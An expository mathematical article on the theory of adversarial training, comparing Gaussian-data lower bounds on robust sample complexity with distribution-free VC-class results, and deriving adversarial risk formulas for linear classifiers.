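# Gaussian data, linear classifiers and distribution-free results in the theory of adversarial training

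## Adversarial risk, adversarial training and the kinds of assumption a theorem can make

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that it stays accurate when someone tampers with its inputs. Unlike ordinary training, it alters each example before fitting the model to it, choosing the change within fixed limits that most increases the model's error. Researchers developed it in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that look normal to a person but that a trained model gets wrong because of a small, carefully chosen change. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) reproduces a well-known case in which a neural network labelled a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after an alteration too faint to see.

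Much of the theory concerns how much data robust learning needs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that for a simple family of Gaussian data, robust learning takes far more examples than ordinary learning. In August and September 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors. Of these two results, only Montasser's assumes that a perfectly robust classifier exists. Neither contradicts the 2018 result, because the theorems differ in what they assume and which distributions they cover.

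### Standard risk and adversarial risk

Take an input $x$ with a label $y$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$, both drawn from some distribution $D$. The standard risk of a classifier $f$ is the probability that it errs on a fresh, unperturbed example. For the adversarial risk, fix for every input a perturbation set $U(x)$, the set of altered inputs from which the adversary may choose. The adversarial risk is then

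$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\text{some } z \in U(x) \text{ has } f(z) \neq y\right].$$

Many papers call the adversarial risk the robust risk. For images, the usual perturbation set $U(x)$ is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, which lets the adversary change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. If $U(x)$ contains only $x$, the adversarial risk equals the standard risk.

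Suppose the examples lie in a plane and the classifier is a straight line, with $+1$ on one side and $-1$ on the other. The adversary can move each example anywhere in a square that reaches $\varepsilon$ in each direction, which is the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The classifier makes a standard error when the example lies on the wrong side of the line, and an adversarial error when any part of the square does. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and a positive example sits at $(0.4, 0.1)$. The rule "positive if $x_1 + x_2 > 0$" classifies the example correctly, but the adversary can move it to the corner $(0.1, -0.2)$, where the sum is negative. The rule "positive if $x_1 > 0$" classifies the whole square correctly. Adversarial training can therefore prefer a different line from ordinary training.

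This definition treats the original label as correct at every point of $U(x)$. Gourdeau calls it constant-in-the-ball robustness and contrasts it with exact-in-the-ball robustness, which compares the classifier with the true labelling rule at the perturbed point. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, Gourdeau proves that distribution-free learning is impossible for all but trivial classes when an adversary can flip a single bit of a binary input.

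Suppose the true label is either the first bit or the second, and the two bits always agree in the data. A learner cannot distinguish the two rules from any sample, but flipping one bit produces an input where they disagree, and any classifier's prediction there is wrong under one of the rules. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the adversary can defeat either rule by flipping the bit that rule uses, so each has adversarial risk one and the learner no longer has a perfect rule to match. The 2026 theorems use this definition.

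### Adversarial training and its idealised form

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. With model parameters $\theta$ and a loss $L$ it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{z \in U(x)} L(\theta, z, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed input where the current model's loss is highest, and the outer minimisation is the training, which chooses parameters that keep this loss low. In practice the learner has only $n$ examples, so it replaces the expectation with an average over the sample.

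Theorists usually study a cleaner version. Robust empirical risk minimisation, or RERM, picks from a class $F$ of classifiers one with the fewest adversarial errors on the training sample:

$$\hat f \in \arg\min_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{z \in U(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\{f(z) \neq y_i\}.$$

Hanneke and Shaeiri describe RERM as a formalisation of adversarial training, and Montasser describes the practical methods as heuristics that implement RERM. These methods differ from RERM for several reasons.

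In practice, training minimises a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy instead of the number of errors. The number of errors is constant almost everywhere as a function of the parameters, so its gradient does not show how to change them to reduce it. The parameters that minimise the surrogate loss need not minimise the number of errors.

The attack is also approximate, because it finds only a local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the perturbation set and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, projecting back into the set whenever a step leaves it. To check how much the starting point matters, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that gradient methods would not find a much higher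 loss, though, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out an isolated maximum where the loss is far higher. The outer minimization problem is non-convex for a neural network, so stochastic gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to reach the minimum.

These differences matter more for some theorems than for others. A lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm also applies to real adversarial training, but a guarantee for RERM applies only to the extent that training returns something close to what RERM would.

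### From training error to future error

Even perfect optimisation would leave a statistical problem, the generalization gap, which is the difference between a classifier's error on its training sample and its error on fresh data. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, and it could fit the training images even under attack. Its accuracy under attack was about 50 points lower on test images, at 47%. On unperturbed test images its accuracy was about 87%, and the gap was much smaller. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the same approach reached around 90% accuracy under attack, with only a small drop from training to test.

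The sample complexity is the smallest sample size $n$ for which some learner, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, returns a classifier whose adversarial risk is within $\eta$ of the best in the class. (Learning theorists often write $\varepsilon$ for this tolerance, but here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius.) In the distribution-free version, the same $n$ must work for every distribution.

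The classical route to such a guarantee is uniform convergence, which means that training error and true error are close for all classifiers in the class at once. Suppose they differ by at most $\gamma$ throughout. Write $\hat R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ for adversarial error on the sample, $\hat f$ for the output of RERM and $f^*$ for the best classifier in the class. Then

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\hat f) \le \hat R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\hat f) + \gamma \le \hat R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f^*) + \gamma \le R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f^*) + 2\gamma.$$

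The middle step holds because RERM has the lowest training error by construction. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) bounded $\gamma$ using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class can match random signs on the sample. Uniform convergence is sufficient for learning but not always necessary, and a learner that does not rely on it can succeed where RERM fails.

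Another measure of the size of a class is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way for some placement of the points. The standard example is the class of half-spaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary. In the plane, a line can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points can be split in all sixteen. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them. If the four form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of half-spaces is therefore 3 in the plane, and it is $d+1$ in $d$ dimensions.

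Without an adversary, a class is learnable for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension $v$ is finite. The number of examples required is of order $(v + \log(1/\delta))/\eta$ if some classifier in the class makes no errors, and of order $(v + \log(1/\delta))/\eta^2$ in general.

Learning theorists call a problem realizable when some classifier in the class makes no errors, and they call the general case agnostic. Realizability is a stricter condition under attack, because some classifier in the class must have zero *adversarial* risk. In the drawing, this means that almost no square may touch the line. The Gaussian model that Schmidt and colleagues studied, with two normal distributions centred at opposite points, never meets this condition because the tails of each distribution extend over the whole space. The model therefore belongs to the agnostic case even when the best achievable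 error is tiny.

What the learner may output also matters. A proper learner must return a member of the class, as RERM does. An improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote of three half-spaces, which is generally not a half-space because its boundary bends. In ordinary learning, a proper learner can learn any class of finite VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that, with an adversary, some of these classes can be learned only by an improper learner.

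### Four places for an assumption

A theorem about robust learning can restrict the data distribution, the class of classifiers, the perturbation set or the learning algorithm. Results that look alike often differ in which of these they restrict.

Schmidt and colleagues assumed a form for the distribution but did not restrict the classifier class or the algorithm. They described fixing the class and allowing any distribution as a "natural dual perspective", and asked whether the order of $d$ examples that suffices for ordinary learning of half-spaces would also suffice against an adversary. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) showed in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that it does for the usual norm-bounded attacks. They defined an adversarial VC dimension and found that it equals the ordinary VC dimension for half-spaces. It can be larger or smaller for other combinations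 of class and adversary, so the result depends on assumptions about the class and the perturbation set, but not about the data distribution.

Assumptions about the algorithm matter most when the aim is to describe how training proceeds. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies stochastic gradient descent on a stream of independent examples from a mixture of two Gaussians. The table lists it alongside the other results.

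| Result | Data distribution | Class of classifiers | Perturbation set | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues, lower bound | Gaussian model, mean unknown | any | $\ell_\infty$ ball | any |
| Cullina and colleagues, half-spaces | any | half-spaces | norm-bounded | RERM |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | any | finite VC dimension | any, known to the learner | a particular improper learner |
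| *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* | two-class Gaussian mixture | generalized linear models | $\ell_2$ ball | streaming gradient descent |

When people call a result "assumption-free", they usually mean that it does not restrict the data distribution. The result still assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that the test example comes from that same distribution before the adversary alters it. The class of candidate functions must also have limited size, because if it included every function, the labels in the sample would not constrain the label of an unseen input.

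Some results fall between assuming Gaussian data and assuming nothing about the distribution. Gourdeau, for example, proves some guarantees for log-Lipschitz distributions, a broad family in which neighbouring inputs have similar probabilities. The perturbation set deserves the same scrutiny as the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

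Gaussian assumptions are still in use. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), from October, names both Gaussian data and a linear model in its title. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from November, still divided earlier work into parametric theory, mostly for Gaussian mixtures, and theory with no parametric model.

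### Three kinds of statement

Theorems also differ in what they establish about the distributions they cover. An upper bound for all distributions gives a number of examples that is always sufficient, provided the examples are drawn independently. It applies to both Gaussian mixtures and photographs, but it may greatly overstate the number either one needs.

A lower bound for some distribution shows that, on certain data, no learner in the stated class succeeds with fewer than a given number of examples. One such case rules out a better universal guarantee, but it does not show that other data are equally hard. A lower bound for a single distribution known in advance would be trivial, because the learner could ignore the sample and output the best classifier for that distribution. Schmidt and colleagues avoid this by drawing the mean of the Gaussian model at random and hiding it from the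 learner, so their bound is about a family of distributions.

An exact result for one distribution gives the error itself, often in the limit where the dimension and the number of examples grow together. It can distinguish two training methods that satisfy the same upper bound. The proof covers only that distribution, so extending the result to other data takes a further argument.

Distinguishing these kinds of assumption shows that the results of 2018 and 2026 are consistent. Schmidt and colleagues compared ordinary and robust learning on the same data. In their Gaussian model, one example is enough for ordinary learning, while robust learning against a fixed $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $\sqrt{d}$. The 2026 theorems compare each task on the data that are hardest for it. For half-spaces in $d$ dimensions, ordinary learning on its hardest distributions already takes a number of examples proportional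 to $d$. Because $\sqrt{d}$ is well below that, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning in the Gaussian model without increasing the number needed in the worst case.

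## Why Gaussian data and linear classifiers can be solved exactly

The $\sqrt{d}$ result of Schmidt and colleagues comes from a model simple enough to solve by hand. If the classifier is linear, the adversary's best attack has a formula. If the data are also Gaussian, so does the error that the attack causes. Some steps need only one of these assumptions, and those that don't need the Gaussian assumption hold for any data.

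### The adversary's best move

A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$ and predicts the sign of the score. It is correct when the margin $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin to

$$y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x + y\,w\cdot\delta .$$

The adversary controls only the last term, which does not involve $x$. The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value that $w\cdot u$ can take when $u$ has norm at most one. A perturbation of norm at most $\varepsilon$ can therefore lower the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and no more:

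$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the adversary moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the margin, so the margin falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the adversary moves the input straight towards the boundary, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. In the earlier example with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and a positive example at $(0.4, 0.1)$, the rule "positive if $x_1 + x_2 > 0$" has margin 0.5 and $\|w\|_1 = 2$, so the $\ell_\infty$ attack reduces the margin to $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$. The rule "positive if $x_1 > 0$" has a smaller margin, 0.4, but $\|w\|_1 = 1$, so its margin after the attack is $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$.

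The identity also simplifies training. The usual surrogate losses (hinge, logistic and exponential) never rise as the margin grows, so the perturbation that minimises the margin also maximises the loss. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, use this to turn the min-max problem into an ordinary minimisation:

$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

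For these losses the problem is convex, so every local minimum is global. This argument holds for any data distribution.

A neural network has no such formula, and because its loss is not a concave function of the perturbation, gradient methods only approximate the worst attack. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, point out that training is easier because networks usually have many more parameters than they need to fit the data, while the adversary can adjust only the coordinates of a single input.

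Even for linear classifiers, the formula does not describe every version of adversarial training. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a procedure that attacks the current model, refits the model to the attacked examples, and repeats. The features are independent given the label but need not be Gaussian. If a feature's mean is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the attack can push the mean across zero. The refitted model then drops the feature or reverses the sign of its weight, and a reversed weight makes the next attack push the other way. The paper proves that with enough such features and strong enough regularisation, the weights never converge. Replacing the attack with the formula and minimising the resulting loss gives these features zero weight. In the paper's synthetic experiment, the alternating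 procedure reached perfect standard accuracy and zero accuracy under attack.

This result applies when the model is refit completely between attacks. Taking one small gradient step after each attack is subgradient descent on the convex loss above, and it does converge with suitable step sizes.

### Regression and regularisation

The same reasoning works for regression, where $y$ is a real number and the loss is the squared residual. A perturbation changes the residual from $y - w\cdot x$ to $y - w\cdot x - w\cdot\delta$. The term $w\cdot\delta$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and the adversary chooses the end that makes the residual larger in absolute value. Hence

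$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y - w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y - w\cdot x| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, used this form to compare adversarial training with older methods. Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared loss plus terms that grow with $\|w\|_*$, so adversarial training penalizes large weights. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks the penalty involves the $\ell_1$ norm, as in the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the coefficients from $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso as the penalty strength varied.

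Under $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarial training resembles ridge regression, which penalises the squared $\ell_2$ norm. But when $\varepsilon$ is large, adversarial training sets every weight to zero, while ridge regression only shrinks them. When there are more parameters than examples and $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold that depends on the data, adversarial training gives the solution with the smallest dual norm among those that fit the data exactly.

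Links of this kind predate the study of adversarial examples in neural networks. Robust optimisation is the problem of choosing the decision that does best under the worst data errors in a given set. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes results showing that $\ell_2$-regularised regression and the lasso both solve problems of this type.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a similar equivalence for classification. A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, $[1 - \text{margin}]_+$, plus a penalty on the norm of the weights. (The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero.) If no linear classifier separates the training data, then

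$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_i\big[1 - y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big]_+ = \min_{w,b}\Big\{c\|w\|_* + \sum_i\big[1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+\Big\}.$$

Moving $x_i$ by $\delta_i$ raises its hinge loss by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, so a total budget of $c$ can raise the summed loss by at most $c\|w\|_*$. The adversary can reach this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, which must exist because the data are not separable.

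In this theorem the adversary has one budget for the entire sample. In adversarial training every example has its own budget of $\varepsilon$, and the norm moves inside the loss, which becomes $[1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i + b) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*]_+$. An example with a large enough margin then adds no penalty. Xu and colleagues considered individual budgets too conservative, because they let the adversary perturb every example by the full amount at once. Training with a shared budget is therefore closely related to adversarial training, but the two methods can choose different classifiers.

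### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

An $\ell_\infty$ attack moves each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, but it can move the score by as much as $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If the $d$ weights have average magnitude $m$, this shift is $\varepsilon m d$, which grows with the dimension. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) concluded that "linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Researchers had previously speculated that the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

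Their simplest demonstration used a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, moving each pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction raised the error rate to 99%. They then attacked neural networks by treating them as linear, using the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. This fast gradient sign method made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered MNIST digits. A network of the same kind trained on such examples misclassified 17.9%.

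Goodfellow and colleagues also compared adversarial training with an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty added outside the loss. They found the outside penalty much harsher, since it still applies when the model is already confident. Adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but an $\ell_1$ coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too large for the network to fit its training data well.

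The success of the attack shows that a linear approximation is good enough to find errors, but it does not show that networks are linear near their inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the second claim by computing the pieces on which a network is exactly linear. An input and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the network was much less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This is strong evidence against the linear explanation for neural networks, though the calculation for linear models still holds.

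A network can also defend against attack by representing a function that is constant around each training point but still gives different points different labels, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted. A linear score cannot do this, so a theory of linear classifiers does not show how hard such functions are to learn.

### The adversarial risk on Gaussian data

For a linear classifier and any distribution at all, the dual-norm identity gives

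$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(w) = \Pr\big[y\,w\cdot x \le \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big].$$

What remains is to find the distribution of the margin. In the Gaussian model, $x$ equals $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Multiplying by $y$ turns the mean into $\mu$ for both classes and leaves the noise distribution unchanged, because the noise is symmetric. Any projection of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, so the margin is normal with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal,

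$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(w) = \Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ in this formula gives the standard risk. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi build their analysis on the formula, as do Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*.

For non-Gaussian data, the mean and variance of the margin do not determine the risk. Suppose the mean margin after the attack is three standard deviations above zero. The adversarial risk is then about 0.13% for Gaussian data. Without the Gaussian assumption, Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, guarantees only that the risk is at most 10%, and some distributions reach that limit.

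We now find the best weights for spherical noise, $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$. Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant doesn't change the classifier or its risk, so we can fix $\|w\|_2 = 1$ and maximise $w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_*$.

Under $\ell_2$ attacks the dual norm of $w$ is also 1, so the penalty is the same for every $w$. The best $w$ is therefore proportional to $\mu$, as it is without an adversary. The adversarial risk is $\Phi(-(\|\mu\|_2 - \varepsilon)/\sigma)$, provided $\varepsilon < \|\mu\|_2$.

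Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks each weight should have the same sign as the corresponding coordinate of $\mu$, and the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\sum_j |w_j|\,\big(|\mu_j| - \varepsilon\big).$$

A coordinate with $|\mu_j| \le \varepsilon$ cannot increase the sum, so it gets zero weight. For the others, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that $|w_j|$ should be proportional to $|\mu_j| - \varepsilon$. If at least one coordinate of the mean exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, the solution is

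$$w_j \propto \operatorname{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max\big(|\mu_j| - \varepsilon,\ 0\big).$$

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. With $\mu = (1, 0.5, 0.2)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it gives weights proportional to $(0.7, 0.2, 0)$.

Two problems that are equally easy without an adversary can therefore differ greatly under attack. Dan and colleagues give an example with $\sigma = 1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon = 6/\sqrt{d}$. The mean in the first problem is 6 in the first coordinate and zero elsewhere, while the mean in the second is $6/\sqrt{d}$ in every coordinate. Both means have length 6, so the best standard risk is about one in a billion for both problems. The adversary can cancel the second mean completely, so no classifier does better than guessing. The attack reduces the effective length of the first mean only from 6 to $6 - 6/\sqrt{d}$, a negligible change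 in high dimension.

For a general covariance $\Sigma$, the best weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z)$, where $z$ is the allowed perturbation that brings the mean $\mu$ closest to zero, with distance measured relative to the noise covariance. For spherical noise, an $\ell_2$ adversary shortens $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$ and an $\ell_\infty$ adversary shrinks each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, which gives the two solutions above.

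### Results that reach beyond a fixed linear classifier

When the classes are equally likely, no classifier, even one with a curved boundary, does better than the linear one the formula finds. Dan and colleagues give a short proof. The adversary can always ignore the classifier and shift every input by $-yz$. The shifted data are Gaussian with class means $y(\mu - z)$, and the best ordinary classifier for them is the linear one with weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z)$. Its error on the shifted data is therefore a lower bound on every classifier's adversarial risk. The linear classifier reaches this bound on the original problem, because the shift is the worst possible attack against it. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had already proved the result using the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently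 as possible.

Dobriban and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for $\ell_2$ attacks through Gaussian isoperimetry. Among all regions with the same probability under a spherical Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when it grows by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. An $\ell_2$ adversary enlarges a classifier's error region this way. Replacing each class's error region with a suitable half-space of equal probability therefore never increases the adversarial risk. They also show that the two half-spaces can be combined into one linear classifier. The proof also covers classes of unequal size.

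Gaussian data also allow proofs of lower bounds that hold for every learning algorithm. Suppose the unknown mean is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the learner sees $n$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Given the sample, the posterior distribution of the mean is also Gaussian, centred at $\sum_i y_i x_i/(n+\sigma^2)$ with variance $\sigma^2/(n+\sigma^2)$ in each coordinate. The posterior contains everything the sample reveals about the mean, so a limit on the best performance achievable with it applies to every algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues proved their lower bound this way. Dan and colleagues, who considered the Gaussian prior crucial to that method, later obtained lower bounds without a prior by reducing the problem to ordinary classification.

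The risk formula applies to a given $w$, but training fits $w$ to a random sample. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem, a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes, makes it possible to predict the result. It replaces an optimisation problem that contains a large Gaussian random matrix with a simpler one that contains only Gaussian vectors and has the same limiting value. In the proportional regime, where the sample size and the dimension grow together at a fixed ratio, the simpler problem reduces to one with only a few unknown numbers. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi used the theorem to find the limits of the three quantities in the risk formula, and hence the exact accuracy of the trained classifier. The method needs Gaussian data, and it needs a linear classifier because the dual-norm identity then gives a convex loss.

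### The defence of simple models

Schmidt and colleagues acknowledged that their data models are much simpler than image datasets, but called this simplicity "a strength". They argued that specific distributions allow proofs of information-theoretic lower bounds, which hold for any algorithm. They added that hardness in a simple problem carries over to any more complicated setting that can "simulate" it. Dobriban and colleagues also defended Gaussian models, arguing that they approximate many datasets well and are easier to interpret.

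A lower bound proved for Gaussian models also holds for any larger family of distributions that contains them, because a learner that succeeds on every distribution in the family must also succeed on the Gaussian ones.

Results for the Gaussian model may not carry over to other datasets, as a second model from Schmidt and colleagues illustrates, in which every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. As in the Gaussian model, one example is enough for ordinary learning, and linear classifiers need many more under attack. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any perturbation smaller than one, so a classifier that rounds first needs no more data than ordinary learning does. Whether a set of photographs behaves more like the first model or the second is an empirical question.

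The defence does not extend to upper bounds, because a larger family may include distributions that are harder to learn than the Gaussian ones. For instance, learning half-spaces in general can take far more examples than the one that is enough in the Gaussian model.

It also doesn't support claims about which method is best, since the ranking can change even among Gaussian models. Schmidt and colleagues used the average of $y_i x_i$ as their weight vector, which works well in the low-noise setting they studied. Dan and colleagues point out that this average converges to $\mu$ with more data, while the best weights under $\ell_\infty$ attacks are the soft-thresholded $\mu$. One of their simulations has 50 dimensions, unit noise, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and a mean of 1.1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the others. By the formula above, the weights $\mu$ have an adversarial risk of about 20%,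 against 16% for the thresholded weights, and more data will not close that gap.

The choice of loss can matter just as much. Some early analyses used a linear loss, the negative of the margin, because it gives the trained weights in closed form. Dobriban and colleagues compared it with the hinge loss on five-dimensional Gaussian data. As the sample grew, the gap between adversarial and standard risk stayed large under the linear loss but shrank under the hinge loss. Someone who studied only the linear loss could easily mistake an effect of the loss function for an effect of adversarial training.

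## 2018: the Gaussian model in which robust learning needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues compared how many examples are needed to bring the standard risk down to 1% with how many are needed to bring the adversarial risk down to 1% on the same data. They used the Gaussian model with spherical noise and set its scale so that one example is enough for the standard risk. The mean vector $\mu$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of one. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$. In high dimension, the noise in a single coordinate can therefore be much larger than the mean, and a classifier must combine weak evidence from many coordinates to do well.

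Their learner averages the vectors $y_i x_i$ and uses the result as its weights. With high probability, one example is enough for this classifier to have a standard risk of at most 1%. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, it has an adversarial risk of at most 1% once

$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for some constant $c$. For smaller $\varepsilon$, one example is still enough.

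The lower bound covers every learning algorithm, including neural networks and methods with unlimited computing power. Suppose that $\mu$ comes from a standard normal distribution, so that its length is close to $\sqrt d$, and that $\sigma$ is a constant times $d^{1/4}$. If

$$n \le c'\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

then the expected adversarial risk is at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$. No lower bound could go above one half, because a classifier that always answers $+1$ is right on half the examples and no attack can change its answer. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the two results together put the sample size for robust learning at $\sqrt d$, up to a factor of $\log d$.

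### The proof of the lower bound

Let $m = \sum_i y_i x_i/(n+\sigma^2)$ be the posterior mean of $\mu$ from the previous section. A fresh positive example is $\mu$ plus noise, so given the sample it is normal with mean $m$, and a fresh negative example is normal with mean $-m$ and the same covariance.

If every coordinate of $m$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, the adversary can subtract $m$ from every positive example and add $m$ to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so the input gives no information about the label. If the learner's classifier answers $+1$ with probability $p$ on this distribution, it errs on a fraction $1-p$ of the positive examples and $p$ of the negative ones, which averages to one half for any $p$.

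It remains to find how often $m$ is small enough. Averaged over the draw of $\mu$ and the sample, each coordinate of $m$ is normal with mean zero and variance $n/(\sigma^2+n)$. For a vector $v$ of $d$ independent standard normal variables, the expected adversarial risk is therefore at least

$$\frac12\Pr\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\ \max_j |v_j| \le \varepsilon\right].$$

The largest of $d$ standard normal variables is usually close to $\sqrt{2\log d}$, so the probability is near one when $n$ is well below $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\log d)$. Setting $\sigma^2$ proportional to $\sqrt d$ gives the theorem. With few examples, the posterior centre stays close to zero in every coordinate, so the adversary can cancel it.

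The adversary in this proof does not use the classifier. It applies one fixed shift per class, which works against every learner trained on the same sample. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to transferability, the observation that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool others. The argument also covers a milder threat, in which the mean of the test data moves by up to $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate but nobody alters individual inputs.

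### An example in 10,000 dimensions

Take $d = 10{,}000$, a mean vector of all ones, $\sigma^2 = 43$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and use the average of $y_i x_i$ as the weights $w$. With one example, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 6.56. The three quantities in the Gaussian risk formula are then close to

$$w\cdot\mu \approx 10{,}000, \qquad \|w\|_2 \approx \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 44} \approx 663, \qquad \|w\|_1 \approx 52{,}900.$$

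The last figure follows because a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 6.56 has an average absolute value of 5.29. The standard and adversarial risks are

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{10{,}000}{6.56\times 663}\right) = \Phi(-2.30) \approx 1.1\%, \qquad \Phi\left(-\frac{10{,}000 - 0.25\times 52{,}900}{6.56\times 663}\right) = \Phi(0.74) \approx 77\%.$$

Under attack, this classifier does worse than one that ignores its input. (The adversarial figure varies by a few percentage points with the draw of the example.)

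The attack succeeds because the weights are noisy. On an unperturbed input, the noise in the weights is independent of the noise in the input, and their products largely cancel in a sum over 10,000 coordinates. The adversary chooses the sign of each perturbation according to the sign of the weight, so every perturbation lowers the classifier's margin. Coordinate $j$ lowers it by $\varepsilon|w_j|$, whether the weight reflects signal or noise, for a total of $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Here the noise makes $\|w\|_1$ more than five times as large as it would be for the true mean.

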